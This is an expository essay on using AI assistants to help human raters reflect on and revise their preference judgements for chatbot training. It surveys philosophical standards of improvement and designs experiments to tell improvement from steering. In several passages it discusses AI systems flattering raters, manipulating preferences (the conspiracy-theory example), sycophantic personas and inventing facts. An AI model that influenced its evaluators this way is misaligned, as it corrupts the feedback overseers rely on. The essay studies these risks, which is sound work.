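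Five computer science graduate students tried the maps. Each chose one of fifteen requests from CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of public input on how its models should behave. They spent about ten minutes ranking four replies, then described the ideal reply and the considerations that should govern it. After that, they spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the map as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and said whether their descriptions had changed. Ye and colleagues told them to imagine a chatbot that serves many kinds of people, so the students were judging what would suit the public as well as themselves.

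| Request | First ideal reply | After using the map |
|---|---|---|
| Why are skin-whitening products popular in some Asian countries? | Say that they promote a harmful beauty standard, without lecturing | Give the historical and commercial background, then ask what the person wants to explore |
| Polish an essay that calls colonisation a blessing for indigenous people | Refuse, correct the history and offer a balanced account | The same refusal, plus a new consideration: how people could use the information for harm |
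| A blog title about conquering cancer with a cow urine distillate | Warn that the evidence is inconclusive and acknowledge the person's religious beliefs | The same reply, plus three considerations, including deference to a medical professional |
| Is homosexuality a sin? | Ask which religious tradition and context the person means | A second ideal reply: a neutral overview |
| How to cheat in an exam without getting caught | Refuse and state the consequences | The same refusal, plus a question about why the person wants to cheat and an offer of help |

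A session should record more than the first and last answers. In the colonisation essay example, the student first thought the chatbot should refuse to polish the essay, then thought it could do so for a class exercise, and finally returned to refusal after deciding that people would exploit the exception. A dataset with only the first and last answers would show no change, and would leave out the exception the student considered and the reason for rejecting it.

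Three of the students felt more confident afterwards and two felt less confident, and one of those two said the cause was greater clarity. Seeing more considerations could plausibly lower confidence sometimes, but five people are too few to establish a pattern. It is also unclear how much the map contributed to the revisions, because every student ranked the replies first and then had another 35 minutes to think. They might have made similar changes after the same time with a blank page.

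Ye and colleagues also tested maps for philosophical questions and poems, with five students in each group, and some students felt that the ideas were not their own. One philosophy participant worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", though they found the map helpful in the end. A poet asked, "why am I writing a poem about an idea that's not mine?" The same complaint from the rater would matter for training, because if she follows a consideration without adopting it as her own reason, her second answer may reflect the standards behind the map more than hers.

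In a combined session, the assistant could question her first and show her the map once she has run out of reasons. Asking for her answer both before and after the map would distinguish what she reached by herself from what the map added. But the session would take longer, and after defending A at length, she might search the map for support instead of reading it with an open mind.

### Keeping the assistant's influence small

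The more an assistant does, the harder it is to tell whether it has uncovered a preference or created one. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes to limit how much the assistant does. He observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a friend's question, an email or something on television can make them think about a subject and form a judgement. Armstrong calls each such possible prompt a hypothetical and represents a person's accessible preferences as a map from each hypothetical to the judgement it would produce. Nobody could put all these prompts to one person, so an AI would have to estimate most of the map.

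The prompt has to be short and the first one within a limited period, perhaps a week. These limits are meant to give the AI little power to change the values it is learning, so that the person's reaction stays close to their initial one. In a one-step hypothetical, the prompt raises an issue the person has not considered before, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The person has to go slightly beyond their everyday judgements, but the AI does not estimate what they would think if they were smarter.

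Armstrong (2019) expects a person's reactions to contradict one another, depending on how and when a question is asked. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, a person is deciding what to pay for a small violin. If an AI could ask unlimited questions, it might find that the price varies with the time of day and rises or falls when the description includes the word "handmade". It could then average the prices, or consider which of these influences the person would want to count. In reality it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, and would have to infer the rest from patterns in how they value other things.

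In a one-step session, the assistant would ask the rater a single question, such as whether she would still choose A if the man had only two months' savings, then record her reaction and stop. It could not lead her through a long series of questions, but it could still influence her by which question it chose and how it worded it.

Under Armstrong's limits, the rater could not reconsider her answer in any depth, because her answers after the first question or two would count as tainted. She had to correct the assistant's restatement and test the correction on a new case before she found out that B's tone bothered her. A reader of the violin example objected that people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer, so the early answers may be the tainted ones. A single question may be enough if the rater has overlooked a fact, but it is much less likely to be enough if she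 has to weigh encouragement against caution.

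## Whose standard decides that an answer has improved

A session long enough to bring out the rater's objection to B's tone is also long enough to change her idea of good advice. Suppose she arrives believing that a man who has made up his mind deserves support, and leaves believing that a good friend would first ask about the rent. She now judges reply B better than reply A, but A is still better by the standard she arrived with. "Better by her own standards" can mean at least six things, and her switch is not an improvement under all of them.

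### Six possible standards

If developers counted B as an improvement because the rater prefers it after the session, they would have to accept any process that leaves her content with B. Her later judgement is easy to collect, and there is good reason to trust it, since she has now thought about the man's savings as well as his courage. But she would also approve of B if the assistant had successfully flattered her into choosing it.

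They could instead ask the rater, before the session, whether she would welcome the change. They might tell her that people who talk the case over often come to care more about the rent, and ask whether she would want that to happen to her. This protects her against an assistant that gives her standards she would have rejected. But the question is hard to ask fairly, because hearing the reasons for B would already start her reflecting, and without them she can judge only an unexplained switch away from the answer she prefers.

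She could also approve the procedure before knowing where it will lead, as people agree to accept the result of an election before the votes are counted. She might read that the assistant will ask questions, recommend nothing and let her stop at any time, and then agree to stand by whatever she concludes. Because she would be agreeing only to what she read, her agreement would not cover an assistant that tells her which answer is better, as the annotators' assistant once did.

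John Rawls described a fourth standard, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she is less sure of, until the two fit together. The rater's principle is that people who have decided deserve support. Then she considers a man with two months' savings and finds that she wants the chatbot to question him. She can narrow the principle to people who know they can pay the rent, which favours B, or keep it and dismiss her reaction to him as nervousness, which favours A. Either revision would make her views consistent, so reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which she should make, and the order in which an assistant raises the cases could influence her choice.

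In 1971, Harry Frankfurt emphasized that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to be moved by the craving. The rater may enjoy A's warmth but wish it influenced her less when she judges advice. In that case, B fits the desires she wants to have. If she thinks warmth matters and wishes she worried less about money, A fits better. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needs a further reason to give it authority over the others. A reflection session can also change desires about desires as easily as it changes the rater's taste in replies.

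The last standard relies on a hypothetical adviser. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) holds that a person's good is roughly what a version of her who was fully informed and made no errors of reasoning would want her actual self to want. The adviser takes the actual person's situation into account. A fully informed rater would know how much the man has saved and would not need B's question. But she would also know that neither the actual rater nor the chatbot has this information, so she might well advise choosing B.

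David Sobel objected that no single adviser could have all the information she needs. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences exclude others. Someone who remembers a hundred careers cannot also know what it is like to have had only one and never wondered about the rest. Connie Rosati doubted that the adviser's opinion would have any authority over the actual person, because so much information would change her character and concerns. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an extreme version of this worry. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version recommends a world of tiny machines that perform a computation the real Carlsmith cannot understand, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith cannot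 tell whether his improved self has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

### When the earlier and later selves disagree

Much of the disagreement between these standards depends on whether the earlier self, the later self, both or neither approves of the change.

| Earlier self | Later self | How the rater might come to choose B | Is B an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | She had assumed the man had savings and is glad to have noticed that he never mentions any | Yes, unless both selves rely on the same error |
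| Disapproves | Approves | She used to find a question about money insulting, and now sees it as a form of care | Disputed |
| Approves | Disapproves | She hoped to judge advice more carefully, and later feels she has become cold | Disputed |
| Disapproves | Disapproves | She chose B to get the session over with | No |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of a change that a person welcomes only afterwards. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and is pleased to see more. Few people would say that the AI had served him well. But someone who hated piano lessons as a child and is grateful for them at thirty also came to approve only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics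 could make the influence on Bob look desirable.

So the two approvals are not enough, and we also have to know how the change came about. One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could have convinced the rater of anything, the rater's new conviction is no evidence for B. Carlsmith finds this test incomplete. People grow attached to their home town and would have grown attached to a different one, yet few regard the attachment as brainwashing. Other influences work only because of their content, such as a novel he imagines that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel beforehand would probably call it brainwashing, but after reading it would call it an insight.

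Bob's case is easier than the altruist's because conspiracy theories are generally false and Bob presumably cared about the truth before he saw any, so his later self ought to take his earlier self's complaint seriously. The rater can check her own change in a similar way. Before the session she thought a question about money was insulting, but she did care how the man would fare. If she now thinks that asking about his savings is a way of caring about him, she can explain the change by a concern she already had. Her earlier self might still weigh it differently, but would see its relevance. If she can explain the change only by a concern the assistant gave her, the case for calling B an improvement is much weaker.

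A person can also welcome a change beforehand and regret it later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate that life. In another example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

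Alice's earlier self has a strong claim, since she foresaw this moment and asked for protection against it. That claim weakens if her health improves, or if she has thought it over and now cares more about enjoying her food. Derek's case is harder. He now knows what a poet's life is like, which is usually a reason to trust the later self. But he had already accepted that he might be unhappy, so his regret shows that he now cares more about being happy, not that he miscalculated. If he had expected to enjoy poetry, his regret would show that he had made a mistake by his own earlier standard.

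The reason for the regret therefore matters. Suppose the rater agreed to the session because she wanted to judge advice more carefully, and three weeks later she notices with regret that she marks down every reply that opens with encouragement. She has always thought that courage deserves respect, so her regret is based on a standard both her selves share, and it counts against B. If she feels regret only because she has had a bad day and wants some kindness from a chatbot, it counts for much less. Sometimes, as perhaps with Derek, the two selves share no standard that settles the matter, so neither has an obvious right to overrule the other.

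### The circularity objection

The hardest cases arise because reflection can alter the standard that people then use to judge it. The objection runs as follows:

1. An answer is better by the rater's own standards only if standards that she holds favour it.
2. She holds her standards at particular times, and reflection can change them along with her answer.
3. When it does, the standards she held before the session may favour A, and the ones she holds afterwards may favour B.
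4. If her later standards decide, B counts as an improvement partly because the session produced the standards that favour it. Any process that changes her answer and her standards together would pass, including one that she would have called manipulation.
5. If her earlier standards decide, she can never discover that those standards were too narrow.
6. To choose between the two sets she needs a further standard, and reflection may have changed that one as well.

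If these premises are right, her own standards cannot always determine whether B is an improvement. The objection does not apply to corrections of fact, such as noticing that the man never mentioned any savings, because they don't change her standards. Carlsmith warns against treating these easy cases as typical. He lists eight ways in which a person's attitudes might be mistaken, and only one is a plain error about how to get what the person wants. In that example, a man tries to make a puppy happy without knowing that it is a robot with no feelings. In another, a woman wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Correcting the facts would not resolve this woman's conflict, because someone would still have to decide which of her attitudes to treat as her standard.

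Economists and lawyers have had much the same argument about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit before cake in a cafeteria. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges that make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In 2017 the economist Robert Sugden questioned whether nudges towards healthy living meet this condition. A person may say she would like to eat better without believing she made a mistake each time she chose cake.

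Sunstein replied in 2018 by dividing the cases into three groups. Some people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it, as a navigation app helps a driver reach an address. Others have trouble with self-control and want help. In the third group, people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself creates the preference by which they later judge it. Sunstein accepted that "as judged by themselves" does not pick out a single answer for this group.

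His concession applies to the rater if two assistants could leave her equally content with opposite answers. Sugden's point also applies to her. She may say that she wants to judge advice carefully without regarding her choice of A as careless, so researchers would have to ask her about that choice.

One way out of the circle is to require the approval of both the rater's earlier and later selves. This drops the assumption, made in premises 4 and 5, that a single set of standards decides. Under this rule, the correction about savings would count as an improvement and what happened to Bob would not. But the rule would also exclude every change that the earlier self would have resisted, however good the reasons for it, so the rater could correct her oversights but never revise a principle. Both selves could also approve a change that isn't an improvement. If the assistant told her that the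 man was deep in debt, when he had said nothing of the kind, both might welcome the switch to B until she reread his message.

### Approving a procedure instead of an answer

The other common reply is to let the earlier self approve the procedure and leave the result open. The rater can then outgrow a principle, because she can agree to a fair discussion without agreeing to its conclusion. Whether people give this kind of approval is partly an empirical question. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* summarises a 2022 survey in which Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 workers in the United States how good social policy is made. They offered seven mechanisms, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking for a long time.

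The respondents disagreed sharply on moral questions. About 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on such beliefs in the next ten years. But on average they approved of all seven mechanisms, and more so when the survey described a future society of highly intelligent, well-educated and well-meaning people. Approval fell when respondents had to assume that the mechanism would contradict their own beliefs, and fell further when it would contradict their view of abortion. Even then, respondents still approved, on average, of every mechanism except asking friends and family.

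Some of this support came from the outcome people expected. They thought each mechanism would move society towards their own current views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation does not account for all of the approval. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge that people in surveys also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Their sample was not representative of the country either.

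In a second survey with the same method, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to eliminate the support. Rewording the answer options made little difference. Agreement dropped when they mentioned that the decision-makers held different political or moral views from the respondent's, and also when they reminded respondents that people have flaws. It dropped much further when they kept the description of the ideal future society but replaced the human decision-makers with benevolent AIs. They take this to mean that people will hand decisions to a mechanism as long as trustworthy humans control it.

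Both surveys concern laws for a whole society, where people have to live with decisions they dislike. A rater who would accept the result of an election about abortion has not agreed to let a conversation change her own opinion of it. The AIs in the second survey also made the decisions, whereas a reflection assistant leaves the decision to the rater. The low support for those AIs is therefore only a weak sign that people would distrust such an assistant. The surveys do show that approval of a procedure depends on who runs it and what people expect it to produce. Developers who ask a rater to approve a session in advance should tell her which way people's answers usually move, even if this makes her less willing to take part.

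Premise 6 is also a problem for advance approval. The rater approves the procedure by her unreflective standards, and she might want a different one after thinking about it. Carlsmith considers three ways to identify the right procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her current attitudes, and by the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions. He finds problems with all three, and the last brings back the same circularity. He concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate an idealised self. They have to decide which processes and possible selves to trust, and in doing so they partly create themselves.

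If he is right, the rater's endorsement of B is partly a decision about what sort of judge she wants to be. It still has value, because people often make such decisions and hold themselves to them. But developers who train on B could not claim to have uncovered a preference she had from the start. They could claim only that she agreed to a certain kind of session, reached B in it and still stood by B later, all of which they could check.

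### Eight objectives for an AI that can change people

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically by letting an AI system's actions change the person who evaluates them. An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Theirs also depends on θ (theta), the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the same action may be worth −100 to a person on Monday and 100 on Friday. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of behaving is best under every θ the person could reach.

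Someone then has to choose which reward function counts. Over a series of steps, two simple choices are

initial reward = R_start(step 1) + R_start(step 2) + … + R_start(last step)

final reward = R_end(step 1) + R_end(step 2) + … + R_end(last step)

where R_start is the reward function the person has at the beginning and R_end the one she has at the end. These correspond to judging by the earlier self and by the later self. Under final reward, an AI that can act only once would already expose Bob to a conspiracy theory. The exposure is worth −100 to Bob as he was and 100 to Bob as he has become, and only the second number counts. Initial reward protects him, but only if the AI meets him early enough. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his reward function, it will keep him one, and will push him back if he starts to have doubts.

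Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | From the third step on, converting Bob pays for itself: −100 + 100 + 100 |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It fixes old views in place, or drives Derek into a life he hates |
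| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on that path, and can still mislead Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how she changes | The AI can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait pays, and the AI cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person's | Somebody has to choose the version |
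| ParetoUD | Every version's, compared with the AI doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

They see standard RLHF as closest to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, which lets a model gain by winning them over, for example with flattery. Training on reflected answers would move the judgement even later, to after a conversation with a second AI system. If the developers then rewarded the reflection assistant for how satisfied people were with their new answers, it would have the same incentive to win them over.

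ParetoUD is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, and it makes the demand for both selves' approval precise. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

expected reward of the AI's behaviour, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

for every θ the person could reach. Among the ways of behaving that pass, the AI picks one that no alternative beats for some θ without being worse for another. The requirement goes well beyond the rater's two actual selves. It gives a veto to every person she could become, including one whom a manipulative assistant could have produced but never did. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, since the Bob who hates conspiracy theories and the Bob who loves them agree on nothing else.

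These are toy examples with invented rewards, but they show that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how people will change, so better knowledge of people would not prevent these failures. They expect designers to face a trade-off between doing very little and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

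### Endorsement at a chosen date

*Constructive Alignment* treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and tries to set limits to it. It criticises ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. In its own framework, an AI system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. The one closest to endorsement is

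D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ (tau) is the whole course of events, including what happened to the person's beliefs and preferences. T is the date of evaluation, θ_T is her preference state on that date, and D measures how dissatisfied she then is with τ. Dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The designers choose ε, the most dissatisfaction they will tolerate.

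The result depends on T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers tolerate dissatisfaction of up to 3 out of 10, and that the rater's dissatisfaction with having chosen B is 1 at the end of the session, 5 after three weeks and 2 after six months. B passes, then fails, then passes again. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this dependence and mentions evaluation over a window of time as an alternative. Over these three dates, B would pass if the scores were averaged, at about 2.7, but fail if it had to pass on every date. A longer wait gives her more experience to judge from, but also more time for unrelated events to change her.

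A rater's endorsement also depends on which revisions she thinks are available. She may be satisfied with B if she can choose only between A and B, but she will be less satisfied if she learns that the chatbot could have combined B's question with A's encouragement, even though her standards have not changed. A researcher who offers her only the two original replies may therefore record more endorsement than she would give with a wider choice.

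This constraint alone would not stop a thorough manipulator, because θ_T is whatever the manipulator has made it. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds a limit on influence, which caps how far the person's expected preferences under the AI can differ from those under a baseline, both in total over time and at any one moment. For the rater, a sensible baseline would be unassisted reflection. Another constraint forbids the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors behind her preferences, which would rule out an assistant that invents the man's debts.

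The limit on influence restricts only how far her preferences move, so it could allow a small push in a bad direction and rule out a large, welcome change of mind. The framework also doesn't specify how to measure dissatisfaction or the distance between two sets of preferences, and it describes these choices as involving value judgements. It is a theoretical sketch with no experiment, and its main use here is to show that a claim of endorsement is incomplete without the date, the alternatives and the baseline.

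### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption made so far that a chatbot should follow people's preferences once someone has worked out which ones to follow. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. The rater prefers B because she thinks good advice should not leave a man unable to pay the rent, but a record of her choice alone omits that reason.

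Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do see a use for informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more or thought harder. These help when someone changes her mind because she has learned something, but not when her values change, since the new values need not be better informed or more rational than the old. The rater's values may have changed in this way when she went from supporting people who have decided to asking about the rent first. If so, reflection could have made B her considered answer without making it more correct.

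They propose instead to align a general-purpose chatbot with the ideal of a good assistant, and want everyone the chatbot affects to help define that ideal. In their view, a good assistant helps people make hard choices without presuming to know what they value or which option is best, and it takes other people's interests into account. They argue that raters already apply standards like these. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, could mark a reply as helpful without wanting it for themselves, because they were judging how good it was as a reply of a certain kind.

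On this view, the rater should ask which reply a good assistant would give the man. Her own taste for warmth matters less, as does the disagreement about it between her earlier and later selves. Reflection could still help her apply the ideal. She might notice that in A the assistant encourages the man to quit, taking a side in a choice that is his to make, while in B it asks for a fact he needs to consider.

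The proposal is still circular, however, because people have to judge what a good assistant does, and reflection can change those judgements too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant lets people's values develop in acceptable ways and does not manipulate them, which assumes that someone can already tell acceptable development from manipulation. The proposal does change who has to be satisfied. If a chatbot serves only the rater, she can decide how much warmth she wants from it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn such things about each user. If it also serves the man, even her lasting endorsement of B does not show that he would accept the standard behind it.

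## How an experiment can tell improvement from change

Even if developers agree to go by the rater's own later judgement, they can learn little from a single switch from reply A to reply B, because she might have switched without talking to the assistant. Comparing raters who talked to the assistant with similar raters who did something else shows how many answers the conversations changed. To find out whether those changes were improvements, researchers also have to ask a good question afterwards, and most of the obvious questions can produce misleading answers.

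### The arms of the trial

Suppose every rater reads the man's message and both replies, picks A, B or "no preference", and writes down her reasons. The researchers then assign the raters at random to six groups, usually called arms. Each arm spends 15 minutes on a different activity, then answers the original question again.

| Arm | Activity | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | An unrelated task, such as proofreading | How often answers change anyway |
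| Unassisted reflection | Answering fixed questions about the case in writing | Against retest: the effect of thinking about the case |
| Fixed text | Reading an AI-written text with considerations on both sides | Against unassisted reflection: mostly the effect of considerations from outside |
| Live dialogue | Talking to a non-directive assistant | Against fixed text: the effect of questions that respond to what she says |
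| Dialogue leaning towards A | Talking to an assistant that dwells on the cost of staying in a job one hates | Against the arm leaning towards B: how far the assistant can steer her |
| Dialogue leaning towards B | Talking to an assistant that dwells on rent and savings | Against the arm leaning towards A: the same |

Without the retest arm, researchers would attribute ordinary variation in people's answers, like that in the kidney study, to the assistant. But the comparison that matters most to developers is between live dialogue and unassisted reflection. A list of fixed questions costs almost nothing and cannot adapt its wording to persuade people, so if it works as well as the dialogue, there is little reason to use the assistant.

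The fixed text is hard to design because if the assistant mentions the man's children and the text does not, the two arms differ in content as well as in form. One solution is to pair each reader with a rater in the dialogue arm and give the reader a text listing the considerations that came up in that rater's conversation. The arms then differ mostly in whether the considerations came up in response to the person's own reasons.

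The two leaning assistants test whether raters adopt whichever answer their assistant favours. If they do, and still stand by their answers a month later, their endorsement cannot show that either answer was an improvement. If both groups move towards B, the case for B is much stronger, though not conclusive, because both assistants may run on the same language model and share a tendency, such as treating caution as the mature view.

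An assistant can also lean towards whatever the person already thinks. In one experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people discussed a topic with AI personas that differed in how sycophantic they were, and reported their opinion and confidence before and after the conversation. A sycophantic assistant would push supporters of A further towards A and supporters of B further towards B, so the average might not move. To detect this, researchers have to compare each person's second answer with their first.

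All six arms should also answer the same questions, because answering questions can change a judgement. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who had to correct a system's errors could underrate its accuracy and distrust it. The system never used their corrections, so its performance cannot explain the effect. The effect did not appear when the task called for more subjective feedback, which is mildly reassuring for a trial about advice.

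Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between arms. If raters who talk to the assistant for longer are also happier with their answers, they may have talked longer because they were enjoying themselves or were already interested in the question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study by Fang and colleagues of chatbot use in which this problem arose. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because they chose how much to use it, the second result does not show that the extra use harmed them.

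It is safer to keep each rater in one arm throughout, either discussing every case with the assistant or answering every case again without it. Having each rater do both might cost less, but a rater who has learned in one conversation to ask about savings will probably ask about them in the next case too, and the two conditions will look more alike than they are.

### What to ask afterwards

The easiest check is to ask the rater whether she is happy with B as she finishes the session, but she may say yes partly because people tend to value what they have just worked for. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that students who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated its dull discussion more highly than students who got in easily. The rater may also want to be polite to the assistant, or to the researchers who evidently built it to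 help her. Adding a retest arm does not remove either problem, since nobody in that arm has worked on the answer or used the assistant.

Her confidence is no better as a measure. An assistant's approval can raise it, as it did for some of Khadar and colleagues' annotators, and a good session might lower it. If she discovers she wants both courage and caution from an adviser, "somewhat sure" may describe her position better than the "very sure" she started with. Confidence is most useful when researchers can compare it with another measure, such as how often people at each confidence level keep the same answer a month later.

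Researchers can check her consistency without asking her how she feels, which makes it seem more objective. They could give her ten similar messages and see whether she treats them alike. But she could become more consistent by adopting a crude rule, such as marking down every reply that opens with praise, so they would need to ask whether she accepts the rule and whether she would make exceptions to it.

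Ordinary people would probably think first of measuring the rater's satisfaction with how the advice worked out. This measure is useful when a person is deciding for herself and can see what follows, but luck affects it heavily. A man who quits his job with no savings may find a better one within a week, and the rater might then regret choosing B, even though a question about money was sensible given what she knew. People also tend to believe, once they know a result, that they saw it coming.

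Waiting gives the rater time to forget how much effort she put in and to feel less warmly towards the assistant. But some raters will not come back. If those who disliked their new answers are more likely to drop out, the remaining raters will make the session look better than it was. So the researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each arm, including those who left, and report how the result changes under different assumptions about the missing answers.

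A blind choice can remove some of the remaining bias. A few weeks after the session, the rater sees her earlier and later answers side by side in random order, without dates, and chooses the one she would want a chatbot to learn from. This works only if each answer includes her reasons. If the answers are just "A" and "B", she is only answering the original question a third time.

The reasons she wrote after the dialogue may be longer and more fluent, perhaps with phrases borrowed from the assistant, and she may pick them because they read well. She may also recognise them. Editing both sets to a similar length would help, and researchers can ask her to guess which answer came later, then check whether the result holds among people who guessed wrong. Even complete blinding would not reveal successful steering, because if the assistant has changed what she cares about, she will judge the unlabelled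 answers by her changed values. The trial therefore also needs the two leaning assistants.

No single measure is enough, but researchers who collect several can pick whichever one favours the assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that such measures can inform one another but are not interchangeable. It recommends stating what would count as a change for the worse, and why. In this trial, before the first rater arrives, the researchers could choose the blind judgement as the main outcome and name a result that would lead the developers to drop the assistant.

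### Defending an answer one never gave

A more basic reason to be careful about asking people whether they stand by an answer is that they may defend one they never gave. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

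In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on 50 people doing the rater's job, each comparing 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

One participant judged two replies explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the reply about the planet Venus, then saw the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and praised it for "specific and accurate information".

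These figures probably overstate how often people failed to notice the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply shown was not the one they had chosen. Some participants justified the swapped reply with reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they had partly kept track of what they chose. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made an error, or that they had clicked on the wrong reply, and carried on. Including these nine, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swap.

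Many of the preferences were probably weak as well. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In an earlier study of moral attitudes, which people presumably hold more firmly than views about two short texts, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. A rater who has spent 15 minutes discussing the man's savings would probably notice if the screen then wrongly showed A as her choice.

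After a month she might not. If the follow-up begins "You chose B. Do you still stand by it?", she may say yes because she agrees with B, or only because she trusts the screen and can think of something to say for B. The question could even create the preference it is meant to measure. Wu cites later experiments in which the effects of a swap persisted. People's altered preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

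The follow-up should therefore show both answers without telling her which was hers. Researchers could also measure how often raters endorse an answer they never gave. Near the end of the study, after the main measures, they could show a few raters the other answer as their own, ask whether they stand by it, and then explain the deception. If 80 percent of those raters endorse it, an endorsement rate of 85 percent among the others would mean very little.

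### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, participants answer questions about their preferences, then answer them again after either a dialogue with an AI assistant or, in the control group, an unrelated task. A month later, everyone who changed an answer chooses between the old and new versions without being told which is which.

| Per 100 people | Dialogue | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 30 | 18 |
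| Later picked the new answer | 20 | 11 |
| Later picked the old answer | 10 | 7 |
| New minus old | 10 | 4 |

The net gain from the dialogue is

(20 − 10) − (11 − 7) = 6 per 100 people.

Looking only at the dialogue arm would overstate the benefit. People later preferred their new answer in two-thirds of that arm's 30 changes, but 18 people in 100 would have changed their answer anyway. Of the 12 additional changes, 9 led to an answer that people later picked and 3 to one that they later rejected, so the gain is again 6.

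The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who was in which arm, and the same share of people came back in each.
- People who kept their first answer gained and lost nothing. In fact, the dialogue may have given some of them better reasons, or talked others out of a change they would have welcomed.
- Every change counts equally, so a slight improvement for one person cancels a serious mistake by another.
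- The blind choice reflects the person's own standards, and the dialogue did not replace those standards with the assistant's.
- Any tendency to pick the newer answer for other reasons is equally strong in both arms.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. A person who has talked about an answer for 15 minutes is more likely to recognise it a month later than someone who gave it after proofreading. If recognition alone led 3 of the 30 people in the dialogue arm to pick the new answer instead of the old, the corrected count would be 17 to 13, and the net gain would be (17 − 13) − (11 − 7) = 0. Recognition affecting three people in a hundred would therefore erase the whole effect.

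Chance could also hide a net gain of 6 per 100 people. Each person scores +1 for later picking a new answer, −1 for later picking the old one, and 0 for never having changed. With 100 people in each arm, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gain would run from about −7 to +19 per 100. The trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 6 per 100. Giving each person several cases would reduce that number, but not in proportion to the number of cases, because one person's answers tend to resemble one another.

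How to interpret the difference of 6 also depends on the control. If people who reflected alone in writing also scored 10, the dialogue arm would still score 6 higher than the retest arm, but the assistant would have added nothing to what people gain by reflecting alone.

### When choices conflict with principles people accept

Decision researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that lead many people to contradict a basic principle of rational choice. In the first, a person chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second, the options are an 11 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of five million, and many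 people choose the chance at five million.

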